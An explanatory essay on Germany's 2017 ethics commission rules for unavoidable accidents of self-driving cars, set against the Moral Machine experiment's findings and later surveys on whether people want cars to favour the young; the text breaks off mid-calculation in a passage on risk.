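# The Moral Machine experiment and Germany's 2017 ethics rules for automated driving

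## The German rules for unavoidable accidents, 2016 to 2017

Self-driving cars will sometimes have unavoidable accidents, and their programmers can decide in advance what the cars do in them. In June 2017, an expert commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 ethical rules for automated driving. The ninth rule forbids a car in an unavoidable accident to distinguish between people by personal features such as age. In 2018, "The Moral Machine experiment" reported that participants in an online experiment, who made some 40 million decisions from around the world, strongly preferred to spare the young. The paper noted that this preference conflicts with the German rule.

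A dilemma situation is an unavoidable accident in which every course open to the car harms someone. Most discussions of it start from the trolley problem. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who must either stay on a track where five men are working or steer onto another where there is one. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the problem its name, added a case in which someone could stop the tram by pushing a man off a bridge. The puzzle is why turning the tram seems acceptable but pushing the man does not. The German commission took its version from the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel, who in 1951 described a railway official diverting a runaway freight car away from a passenger train and onto three workers. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, objects that Welzel was asking whether to blame the official afterwards,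 which is a different question from what to program into every car beforehand.

The commission focused on Levels 4 and 5 of the industry's scale of automation. At Level 4, the driver can hand all driving to the system under defined conditions of road type, speed range and environment. At Level 5, the vehicle drives itself on every road and in all conditions. The members knew they were writing for the future, and acknowledged that no car in 2017 had the information needed to predict reliably who would be hurt in each possible crash.

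### The commission and its work

Alexander Dobrindt, the transport minister, appointed the commission in July 2016, according to commission member Christoph Lütge's *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The commission first met on 30 September. Udo Di Fabio, a law professor in Bonn and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The other thirteen members included a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and development, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the president of the automobile club ADAC, the head of the consumer organisations' federation, a retired federal prosecutor, and professors of law, ethics and technology assessment.

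Five working groups divided up the subject. Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law at Würzburg, led the group on unavoidable harm. The full commission met five times, test-drove experimental vehicles, and in January 2017 questioned outside experts, including the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin on dilemma situations. Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the final report in Berlin on 20 June 2017, according to *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), a notice from acatech, the German academy of engineering. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out the rules and the discussion behind them in a little over twenty pages.

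### Property, animals and the limits of programming

The commission first sought to keep cars out of dilemma situations. Rule 5 requires manufacturers to use every available technical option to prevent critical situations, from better brakes and sensors to restricting cars to traffic they can handle.

Rule 7 covers the easier of the remaining cases. It gives human life top priority, so the software must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. The commission's members recognized that damaging property could also harm people, for example if a road tanker spilled its oil or a large city lost part of its power grid. A car could not take such consequences into account because it could not forecast them. The commission adopted the simple rule anyway because it judged that the rule was feasible and would prevent the most harm in most cases.

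Rule 8 is about decisions between one human life and another. These depend on the particular situation, including how the people in it behave, and the commission concluded that nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". It noted that under German criminal law, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully, but a court may still find the driver not culpable. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, explain the distinction with an ancient example, the plank of Carneades. Two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can carry only one, and the second pushes the first off. The act is illegal under German law but goes unpunished, because punishing it would amount to ordering the sailor to give up his own life. On the stricter view among German lawyers, only a person whose own life is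 at stake has this excuse, so it does not cover a programmer who makes the decision months before the accident.

The commission had a further worry behind Rule 8, which it explained with the example of a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could go over the cliff and die, or drive on and risk killing the children. In an automated car, the programmer has already made that choice. The commission feared that, even if the choice was right, people would lose their autonomy when their lives were at stake because someone else had decided for them. It was also wary of a state that prescribes a single correct answer for everybody.

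### Rule 9: personal features and human dignity

The first of Rule 9's four sentences strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features" in an unavoidable accident, and names age, gender and physical or mental constitution. In the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with Lütge, the interviewer asked about a car that will hit either a child or an older person. Lütge replied that human dignity is inviolable, so nobody may program a car to hit "the man with the walking frame" when in doubt. The interviewer suggested that most drivers would probably do just that. Lütge did not dispute this, but said that a driver is a human being with a moral framework and the capacity to choose, whereas the commission was deciding how to program a system for future cases.

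In its discussion of victims (part IV, section 1.6), the commission appeals to Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which protects human dignity, and to a judgment on hijacked aircraft. That judgment contains most of the reasoning that supports the first two sentences of Rule 9. The section contains no separate argument about age.

A German law of January 2005 authorised the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the provision void, partly because the federal government lacked the power to use the military in this way. The reasoning relevant to cars concerned innocent passengers and crew, who cannot escape and have no control over what happens to them. The judges held that a state that kills them to save people on the ground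 treats them as "mere objects" of its rescue operation. Di Fabio was not one of the eight judges who signed the judgment.

Some lawyers had argued that anyone who boards a plane consents to this risk, which the court called "an entirely preposterous fiction". Others said that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The court answered that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live, and that officials on the ground could rarely be certain the passengers were doomed. The state also could not rely on its duty to protect the people below, because it may fulfil that duty only by constitutional means. The court saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board, since they created the danger and can end it at any time.

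The court's answer about remaining lifetime also applies to cars. Sparing a child because the child has more years ahead means ranking people by how long they can expect to live. The court had refused to do this even when the difference was between a few minutes and a whole life. It had also written that every person has dignity regardless of characteristics or of physical or mental state, which is close to the list in Rule 9. A commission that accepted the judgment had little left to debate about age.

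### No offsetting

The second sentence of Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another, which means treating the death of some people as justified because it saves others, usually more of them. The German original, the Ethik-Kommission's *Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (2017), uses the word *Aufrechnung*, a German legal term for setting one debt against another.

Here the commission followed the 2006 judgment. It noted that a modern constitutional state keeps absolute prohibitions for a few borderline cases, such as the ban on torturing people in custody, and it put the sacrifice of innocent people in the same class. It acknowledged that constitutional lawyers and philosophers dispute the judgment, but held that lawmakers should follow it. It therefore classed any killing or serious injury of a person by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong "without exception", and it rejected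 any duty to sacrifice oneself for others, even where nothing else would save them.

### Fewer injuries, and the argument from equal risk

Under the third sentence, general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "may be justifiable". At first sight this contradicts the second sentence, because a car that steers towards one person to avoid two seems to be offsetting victims against one another.

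Lütge told the Technical University of Munich that counting victims was "a topic of much debate" among the members, who eventually concluded that reducing the number of casualties can be justified. Asked about the hijacked plane, he said that it contains real people whom we can identify, while a programmer doesn't know who the victims will be and doesn't classify them. He added that severity matters as well as number, so a car should not kill one person to avoid grazing several. The commission's order of priorities is similar. It prefers property damage to injury and injury to death, and then as few people injured or killed as possible.

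The commission reasoned that minimising the number of victims is compatible with human dignity, provided that it reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". In that case, the programming was in the interest even of the person it later kills, before anyone knew who that would be.

In a smaller example, three people know that one day a car will be unable to stop in front of them. One of them will be standing alone and the other two together, and each is equally likely to be the one alone. Whoever the car hits will die. If the software always steers towards the smaller group, each person has a 1/3 chance of dying, because they die only if they are the one alone. If it tosses a coin, each has a 1/2 chance, wherever they stand. If it always steers towards the larger group, each has a 2/3 chance, because they die if they are in the pair. The same reasoning gives the figures for six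 people, one of whom will stand alone.

| The car hits | Risk to each person, one against two | Average deaths, one against two | Risk to each person, one against five |
|---|---|---|---|
| the smaller group | 1/3 | 1 | 1/6 |
| a group chosen by coin toss | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1/2 |
| the larger group | 2/3 | 2 | 5/6 |

Each of the three people would choose the first policy just by comparing their own chances, without needing to care about the others or add up lives. This is how the commission could accept reducing the number of victims as a goal of programming while rejecting the idea that two lives outweigh one.

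The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine harms a few recipients, and nobody knows beforehand which ones, but everyone is better off with the lower risk of infection.

The strength of the argument depends on whether the risks are equal. Suppose one of the three works nights and usually walks home alone, and so has a 60 percent chance of being the lone pedestrian, while the others have 20 percent each. Hitting the smaller group still kills one person per accident, the fewest possible. But the night worker now has a 60 percent risk of being killed, which the coin toss would lower to 50 percent. The policy is no longer in everyone's interest, and the commission cannot reply that it saves more lives overall, because that would be offsetting. A policy of sparing the young has the same problem on any given day, since it makes the child safer by making the pensioner less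 safe.

The contrast with the hijacked plane is also less clear than Lütge suggested. The court struck down a statute, and nobody knew who the passengers would be when parliament passed it, so not knowing the victims in advance cannot be the whole difference. Kirchmair offers two better distinctions. People on the road all face a similar risk, unlike airline passengers and the crowd in a stadium below them, and a car's software usually deals with probabilities of harm, while a missile means almost certain death.

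Hilgendorf, who led the working group on these questions, had rejected the first of those points in a 2015 essay, denying that road users form a community of shared danger. He reached a similar result with a different argument. In his view, saving many people cannot justify killing one, but some wrongs are worse than others, and we have a moral and legal duty to keep deaths as low as possible. The second and third sentences of Rule 9 fit this position fairly well.

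### Passengers and bystanders

Under the last sentence of Rule 9, those who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who do not. The clearest violation would be a car that saves its passenger by swerving onto the pavement and running down a pedestrian. Hübner and White later defended a similar constraint in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018). They argue that software should minimise harm subject to a distinction between people "involved" and "uninvolved" in a crash. They base the distinction either on the difference between negative and positive rights (roughly, rights not to be harmed and rights to be helped) or on the different claims people have.

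The commission also protected passengers. It wrote in section 1.7 that nobody may oblige a car's user to die for others, so protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. It did not explain there who counts as involved, and the two principles are hard to apply together. Lütge described a child suddenly appearing on a narrow road with a rock face on one side and a drop on the other. He said programmers may not decide to sacrifice the driver, so the only option is to brake as hard as possible. The programmer then doesn't have to choose between two deaths, but most of the danger falls on the child, who had no part in putting the car on the road.

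### Where the commission stopped

After arguing for equal risk, the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It hesitated over cases where several lives are already under immediate threat and all that matters is saving as many innocent people as possible. In those cases, it seemed reasonable to the members to demand the course that would kill the fewest people. They admitted that they had not brought their discussions of this question "to a satisfactory end" or reached consensus on every point, and they wanted more research.

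Few people would object if a car sliding towards three people steered so that it hit only one of them, since all three were already in danger. If the car could avoid the three only by hitting a fourth person on the pavement, who had not been in danger, the ban on sacrifice would apply. Many cases fall between these two. A pedestrian in the next lane, for example, may or may not count as already under threat, and the commission gave no test for deciding. Kirchmair reads the unresolved passage broadly, as possibly allowing a car to turn away from three people and hit one or two others, and finds the reasoning as a whole confused.

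The passages can be reconciled using what the commission wrote about liability. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected of it to minimise such risks. The same reasoning could apply to crash software. A manufacturer may use general programming to reduce the expected number of victims, but each resulting death would still be a wrong. This resolves the contradiction on the question of liability, but engineers still have no guidance on what the car should do about the pedestrian in the next lane.

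The federal government took the cautious reading. In its action plan of August 2017, it said that general programming to reduce injuries could be justifiable only under narrow conditions, which were the bans on using personal features, on offsetting and on sacrificing bystanders (Bundesregierung, 2017). It promised to study dilemma situations further and to create a binding legal framework for the software. The principles it listed for that framework were to avoid such situations as far as possible, to put people before property and not to classify people by personal features, but they included no rule about numbers of people.

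## The Moral Machine results of 2018 set against the German rules

Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three other institutions opened the Moral Machine website on 23 June 2016, three months before the commission's first meeting. While the commission was meeting in Berlin, visitors to the site were deciding similar cases. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed the 39.61 million choices made on the site up to December 2017 by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

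The researchers had a practical reason for asking the public. They wrote that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should behave in a dilemma, the agreement would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the cars.

### How the experiment worked

In every dilemma, the brakes of a self-driving car have suddenly failed, and two pictures show the possible outcomes. In one, the car stays on course and kills one group of characters. In the other, it swerves and kills a different group. Asked "What should the self-driving car do?", the participant clicks on the outcome they prefer. In an example from the paper, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

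Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session consists of 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test six attributes, with two dilemmas for each: species (people or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The thirteenth combines characters at random. In every dilemma, the software also varies three other attributes: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Together, the nine attributes allow about 26 million dilemmas.

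According to the online supplement by Awad and colleagues, the software builds an age dilemma from pairs of characters of the same sex. Each pair is a child and an adult, an adult and an elderly person, or a child and an elderly person. The software puts the younger member of each pair on one side and the older member on the other, so the two groups are always the same size. A dilemma between a woman and an elderly woman therefore counts towards the preference for the young, although no child is involved.

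Moral Machine participants always knew who everyone was and that one group would certainly die. The researchers called this technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. When the German commission accepted general programming to reduce injuries, it had in mind a different situation, in which nobody yet knows who the victims will be.

### What an effect of 0.49 means

The team used conjoint analysis, a method in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once, to separate the effects of the nine attributes. The method produces an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each attribute, which is how much the attribute changes the probability that participants spare a group, averaged over all the other attributes.

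For age, the AMCE is 0.49. Participants in an age dilemma must spare exactly one side, so if they spare the younger group with probability *p*, they spare the older group with probability 1 − *p*. The AMCE is the difference between the two:

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 0.49, so *p* = 0.745

Participants therefore spared the younger group in about 74.5 percent of these choices and the older group in about 25.5 percent.

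A remark in the supplement supports this calculation. The team later added some dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as young people against young people, but left them out of the main results. They expected that including them with equal weight would halve the effect. When both groups are young, half of the young people die whatever the participant chooses. The survival rate of the young would therefore fall from 74.5 to about 62 percent, and that of the old would rise from 25.5 to about 38 percent, a difference of about 0.245. The figure of 0.49 applies only to dilemmas that set younger people against older ones.

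The 74.5 percent figure is a share of choices, not the share of people who want cars to favour the young. A figure of about 75 percent could result if half of the participants always spared the younger group and the other half ignored age. It could also result if three-quarters always saved the young and the rest always saved the old, or if everyone leaned towards the young but sometimes gave more weight to something else, such as who was jaywalking. Because the AMCE counts decisions, a person who played ten sessions has ten times the influence of a person who played one, but the effects were similar when the team used only each person's first complete session.

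The team also compared single characters in the random dilemmas. Participants were most likely to spare the baby, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. A girl's chance of survival was 15 percentage points higher than that of an adult man or woman. The elderly characters ranked below the homeless person and just above the dog. So the preference for the young includes a preference for children, even though the figure of 0.49 covers both children and younger adults.

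### Who took part

The participants found the website and chose to play. Among those who filled in an optional survey, about 70 percent were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what society prefers, but argued that the sample resembled the tech-savvy people likely to buy driverless cars first.

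Awad and colleagues had some evidence that the sample's make-up did not produce the main results. None of the nine preferences changed direction between men and women, rich and poor, religious and non-religious, or the oldest and youngest quarters of respondents. For the United States only, they reweighted the answers to match census data on age, gender, income and education, and the strongest effects hardly changed. This correction assumes that, for example, the young women who played resemble those who didn't, which they called a strong assumption.

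### The findings and the rules compared

The researchers described the German rules as the first and only official guidelines for the ethical choices of autonomous vehicles, and used them to interpret their results. The table extends their comparison to all nine attributes. The ranges, read from plots in the supplement, show roughly how the AMCE varies between countries.

| Participants preferred to spare | AMCE across countries | German rule | Comparison |
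|---|---|---|---|
| humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | Rule 7: human life has priority over animals | agree |
| more people over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | Rule 9: no offsetting, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | partly conflict |
| the young over the old | 0.4 to 0.6 | Rule 9: no distinction by age | conflict |
| high status over low status | 0.2 to 0.5 | Rule 9: no distinction by personal features | conflict |
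| lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.25 to 0.45 | no explicit rule | unclear |
| the fit over the less fit | 0.05 to 0.25 | Rule 9: no distinction by physical constitution | conflict |
| women over men | 0 to 0.3 | Rule 9: no distinction by gender | conflict |
| pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | Rule 9: those involved must not sacrifice non-involved parties | weakly agree |
| staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.1 | no explicit rule | unclear |

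The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, sparing more lives and sparing the young. The researchers proposed them as building blocks for discussing machine ethics, or at least as topics policymakers should consider. The preference for sparing humans agrees with Rule 7.

The researchers rightly wrote that Rule 9's ban on distinctions by personal features "clearly clashes with the strong preference for sparing the young". The ban also conflicts with the preferences on gender and fitness, though less sharply. On status, the conflict is less explicit because the rule names age, gender and physical or mental constitution but not wealth or occupation. The words "any distinction based on personal features" are broad enough to cover both, however, and it would be odd to read the rule as allowing a car to prefer an executive to a homeless person, the comparison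 behind the status figure.

Awad and colleagues added a note that they do not value some people above others or suggest that cars should discriminate on any of these grounds. Futurium's *Researchers want to use this tool to learn how machine intelligence can make moral decisions* quotes a *Der Spiegel* interview in which Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's senior authors, explained why they asked about status. He said that self-driving cars could, at least in theory, assign a social significance to every pedestrian and act on it, and that such considerations also influence human drivers.

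### Saving the greater number

The results are harder to compare with the rules on the number of lives saved. Awad and colleagues wrote that Rule 9 takes no clear stance on programming cars to sacrifice the few for the many but "leaves this possibility open", and that such programming would have strong public support. They cited Lütge's article, *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving*, as their source for the rules, rather than the commission's own report.

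"The Moral Machine experiment" states that Rule 9 leaves open whether automated vehicles should be programmed to sacrifice the few to spare the many. This reading fits the rule's third sentence, under which general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable. It fits the ban on offsetting victims against one another less well. It also leaves out the explanation in the report by the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which left the question open only for people already under immediate threat.

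In the Moral Machine's dilemmas about numbers, the software gives both sides the same characters and then adds one to four more to one side. Sometimes the larger group is in the car's path, and the participant can save it only by making the car swerve into people it would otherwise have missed. The German commission rejected this kind of sacrifice. Participants had only a slight preference for staying on course. Its average marginal component effect (AMCE) is 0.06, which means that they chose it in about 53 percent of cases.

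Strong public support for saving the greater number is therefore partly support for something the commission refused to allow, so the participants and the commission disagreed more on this point than the paper suggested. The experiment is less useful for the question the commission left unresolved, which concerns cases where everyone is already in danger, because in the Moral Machine's scenarios only one group is in danger unless the car swerves.

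### Jaywalkers and non-involved parties

Awad and colleagues also connected the last sentence of Rule 9, on non-involved parties, with jaywalking. Participants from poorer countries and countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally, and the researchers concluded that this limits how far the German guideline can apply elsewhere.

They seem to have reasoned that a jaywalker helps create the danger and so counts as involved, while a pedestrian who crosses on green does not. The wording of Rule 9 permits this reading. But in section 1.7 of its report, the commission applied the principle to a car's driver or user, weighing that person's life against the lives of people outside, and did not mention jaywalkers. A car that swerves into a law-abiding pedestrian to spare a jaywalker might still break Rule 9, but the clearer reason would be that it offsets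 one victim against another.

The evidence for the researchers' conclusion is modest, even on their own reading. Across 122 countries, the rank correlation between the rule of law and the preference for sparing pedestrians who cross legally was 0.3. According to the supplement, a one-standard-deviation increase in the World Bank's rule-of-law indicator goes with a rise of 3.4 percentage points in that preference. Participants in all the countries plotted still favoured pedestrians who cross legally.

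The result on the choice between passengers and pedestrians bears more directly on section 1.7. Participants slightly preferred to spare pedestrians, and this preference was about equally weak in every part of the world. If the last sentence of Rule 9 is mainly about cars that protect their users at the expense of outsiders, cultural differences are a smaller obstacle to other countries adopting it than the paper implied.

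### Differences between countries

The team calculated the nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, then grouped countries with similar patterns into three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France, and some countries and territories with French influence.

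The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Awad and colleagues related this to respect for older members of the community, which is stronger in collectivist cultures. Across 87 countries, the rank correlation between individualism and the preference for the young was 0.43.

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, used the public country data to test whether language models that control robots reflect such differences. Among the 117 countries in these data, the one with the weakest preference scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1. For sparing more people rather than fewer, Japan scores 0 and the United States 0.68. Ng and Kasneci point out that participants in every ranked country favoured the larger group and the young, so a low score for either preference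 means that it was weaker, not reversed.

A ban on distinctions by age would thus go against participants' choices everywhere, least in the Eastern cluster and most in the Southern. Much of the rest of the German code would also fit the Southern cluster worst. Participants there had unusually strong preferences for women, fit people and people of high status, which conflict with Rule 9. Their preference for humans over pets, the subject of Rule 7, was much weaker than in the other clusters. Some of the Southern countries are near Germany. In the supplement's finer division into nine clusters, France shares a group with the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia.

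Germany belongs to the Western cluster and, within it, to a subgroup with Switzerland, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives the German AMCEs as numbers. Germany does appear in the country plots, where the effects for age run from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so German participants also spared the young much more often than the old. The 0.49 that the researchers compared with the German rule is the effect for participants worldwide. They noted in the supplement that countries with many participants have more influence on this figure, and that weighting all countries equally or by population would also be open to criticism.

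### The researchers' advice to policymakers

Awad and colleagues did not ask Germany to change its rule, and wrote that their results do not mean policymakers should follow public opinion and let cars favour children, women, athletes or executives. But they added that policymakers who give children no special status must explain their reasons and handle the "strong backlash that will inevitably occur" when an autonomous vehicle sacrifices children in a dilemma.

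The commission's appeal to human dignity had already begun to meet the first challenge. The second is a prediction that the experiment did not test. Participants judged imaginary accidents, so their choices do not show how people who had heard the reasons for a rule would react to a real accident. Awad and colleagues were less certain in their accepted manuscript, the version before final editing. They wrote that preferences "may well change" once cars make such decisions and real people die, and said they hoped the experiment would prompt governments to hold inclusive public consultations. Neither remark appears in the printed article.

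A member of the German commission commented on the paper for the Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?* ("Which ethics should autonomous cars follow?") and disclosed the membership as a possible bias before doing so. The member repeated the commission's view that lawmakers must follow the hijacked-aircraft judgment, and added that the Basic Law forbids discriminatory legislation in any case.

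## Whether people want cars to favour the young, and whether that should count

Moral Machine participants could not say that a car should treat both groups alike. If many of them wanted this, part of the conflict with Rule 9 came from the forced choice rather than their moral views. Bigman and Gray (2020) tested this possibility in three studies, reported in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, which *Nature* published with a reply from the Moral Machine team.

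### Adding the option of equal treatment

For their main study, in April 2019, Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each population by age, gender and ethnicity. They dropped everyone who failed an attention check, which left 2,352. They asked one plain question about each attribute instead of showing pictures of mixed groups. About half of the participants, chosen at random, had to say whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people. The others could also answer that cars should treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

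The forced choice reproduced the Moral Machine's pattern. Paulo and colleagues' 2024 chapter gives the exact age figures from Bigman and Gray's supplement. When forced to choose, 96.1 percent wanted cars to save the children rather than the elderly. The Moral Machine's figure was much lower, at 74.5 percent, but many of its age dilemmas involved no children, and other attributes varied at the same time. When equal treatment was an option, 77.3 percent chose it, 22.2 percent still wanted to save the children, and 0.5 percent wanted to save the elderly. The shift was larger for gender, with 87.7 percent saving the women under a forced choice but 97.9 percent choosing equal treatment when they could.

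These figures also indicate whom the supporters of equal treatment would save if forced to choose. Since Bigman and Gray assigned the questions at random, both halves of the sample should have held similar views. If the 77.3 percent who preferred equal treatment had no leaning at all, they would have split evenly under a forced choice, and only about 61 percent of the forced-choice group would have saved the children. The actual figure implies that about 96 percent of the people who prefer equal treatment would save the child if they had to choose. A car can always ignore age, however, because, as Bigman and Gray point out, its software only has to disregard age or fail to detect it.

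In another of the three studies, 993 Americans chose which of two cars they would allow on the road. One car considered only the structure of the situation, such as the number of people and whether it would have to swerve. The other also considered age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9 percent. This is weaker evidence about age than it seems, because the second car combined age with gender and status. A person who wanted to protect children but objected to favouring the rich had to reject the second car.

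### The dispute over wording

Awad and colleagues replied that Bigman and Gray had made equal treatment sound too attractive, because the first two answers mentioned killing and the third, for equal treatment, did not. They suggested that an equally accurate third answer would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. They asked 843 Americans the same questions with a less comfortable third answer, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring age fell to 61.1 percent, and 38.8 percent wanted to save the young. Much larger majorities wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent). The wording therefore made a difference, though some of the drop may come from the change of sample, since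 the online panel did not match the population.

Paulo and colleagues report that in this second study 81.6 percent wanted to save the larger group and 17.9 percent chose equal treatment. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, a review of a book by Paulo and Kirchmair, suspects that the two figures were swapped. This is unlikely. In the main study 60 percent had preferred to save more lives, so 81.6 percent for equal treatment would have been a dramatic reversal, and Bigman and Gray wrote that only the answers about lawfulness had changed substantially. If Paulo and colleagues are right, most people want cars to save the larger group even when equal treatment is an option, which is firmer than any result on personal features.

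Awad and colleagues also argued that Moral Machine players who believed in ignoring age could have shown it by deciding every dilemma on other grounds. If millions had done so, the measured effect of age would have vanished. That is true, and a player could have done this by always keeping the car in its lane. But that is a lot to expect of someone clicking through 13 dilemmas, and a person who thinks age should not count may still use it to break a tie.

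### What the sliders show

The team had better evidence in data it had not yet published. After the 13 dilemmas, players could explain their decisions on a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and players who wanted equal treatment could set it in the middle. Awad and colleagues analysed the final slider positions for 585,531 users.

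The most common slider position was the middle for gender and fitness, but not for age, where answers leaned clearly towards the young. Status was the only attribute on which players' slider answers contradicted their choices in the dilemmas. They had tended to save the executive over the homeless person, but on the sliders they most often chose equality. Awad and colleagues concluded that the dilemma choices may have revealed a bias that players would not want cars to act on.

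The sliders were flawed, however, because the software started each one at a rough estimate of the player's preference, based on the choices the player had just made, instead of in the middle. Someone who had twice saved the younger group would find the age slider already on the side of the young, and would have to contradict those choices to move it to the centre. Paulo and colleagues suspect that a wish to be consistent discouraged some players from moving the sliders, but add that many did move the age slider closer to the middle.

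Awad and colleagues answered this worry in advance by noting that more than 99 percent of the users moved at least one slider. But that says little about any particular slider, and one of the nine was moved by only 190,862 users, about a third. The team also plotted only the answers of users who had moved the slider in question, and found much the same pattern. This check is also imperfect, because it excludes anyone who was happy to leave the slider in the middle, where it started.

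The result for status is better evidence that the preference for the young is real. The status sliders also started from the players' earlier choices, but players still moved them to the middle. If players had left the age slider in place only to be consistent, they should have done much the same with the status sliders.

### A newer survey with concrete rules

"Treat them equally" is also a vague instruction. A car about to kill either a child or a pensioner cannot treat them equally by saving both. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) therefore separate impartiality from the rule that a car follows. Impartiality, in the sense they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert, only means that certain considerations must not influence a decision, so programmers still need a rule for choosing.

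The first sentence of Rule 9 requires impartiality in this sense, but the choice between impartial policies can affect how many people die. In one of the paper's examples, a car is about to hit a mother and her child. It can swerve left and kill only the child, or swerve right and kill only the mother. A policy of always staying in lane is impartial but kills both, while tossing a coin to choose between left and right is equally impartial and kills only one.

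Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman asked 102 people whether a car should save a child or an elderly person, a man or a woman, and a doctor or a homeless person. Each question also offered one impartial rule as a third answer: the car stays on course, chooses at random, or alternates between the two kinds of victim. Across all the dilemmas, 76 percent chose staying on course when it was the rule offered, against 67 percent for random choice and 61 percent for alternation. Support for an impartial rule was lower in the dilemma about age, where 41 percent chose one and 59 percent wanted to save the child.

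| Third answer offered | Respondents | Ignore age | Save the young | Ignore gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,129 | not offered | 96.1% | not offered |
| treat the lives equally | 1,223 | 77.3% | 22.2% | 97.9% |
| decide without considering personal features | 843 | 61.1% | 38.8% | 92.6% |
| stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 102 | 41.2% | 58.8% | 89.5% |

The last row comes from only 102 respondents, so its margin of error is up to about ten percentage points, and it does not establish that a majority wants cars to favour the young. The groups surveyed also differed in more than the wording they saw. Still, support for ignoring age fell as the researchers described more precisely what that would involve, while support for ignoring gender hardly changed. When people can choose equal treatment, the conflict between public opinion and Rule 9 largely disappears for gender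 but remains for age, though its size depends heavily on the question.

### Why a majority might not matter

Some critics think even a perfect survey would be irrelevant. Armin Grunwald, who heads an institute for technology assessment in Karlsruhe and sat on the German commission, told the Science Media Center that neither games nor surveys can show which norms are ethically permissible. Otherwise, he said, one could poll people after every serious crime and would almost certainly get a majority for the death penalty. He accused the Moral Machine team of a beginner's mistake, the naturalistic fallacy, which here means inferring what people ought to do from what they think.

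Silja Vöneky, a professor of international law and legal ethics at Freiburg who was not on the commission, made the related objection that norms need good reasons and the experiment supplied none. She said that intuitions may reflect prejudice, for example about the position of women, so we should judge them by ethical principles and not the other way round. In her view, human rights already provide such principles. More than 160 states have bound themselves to the UN human rights covenants, which protect life and forbid discrimination, and she argued that no state may write into law a preference that ranks human lives by kind or quality.

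The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar structure. Article 2 protects everyone's right to life, and Article 14 forbids discrimination in securing the Convention's rights, on a list of grounds ending in "other status". An old pedestrian would have an even chance of being spared if the car tossed a coin, but no chance if it always spared the younger person and someone younger was on the other side.

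This argument is strong against ranking people by sex or wealth but weaker against ranking them by age, because public institutions already use age when they cannot save everyone. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, mention the allocation of donor organs and the quality-adjusted life years that health economists use to compare treatments. Vöneky's side could reply that a patient who gets no organ dies of a disease, whereas the car itself kills the pensioner. That reply is stronger when the car has to swerve to hit the pensioner than when the pensioner and the younger person are both already in its path.

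A further gap concerns risk. Lazar and Klein (2018), in *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*, point out that the experiment revealed which person people would save but not how much more that person matters to them. They imagine a car that must choose between a 10 percent chance of killing a child and a 50 percent chance of killing a pensioner. If the child's death counts *w* times as much as the pensioner's, the two options are equally bad when

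0.1 × *w* = 0.5, so *w* = 5

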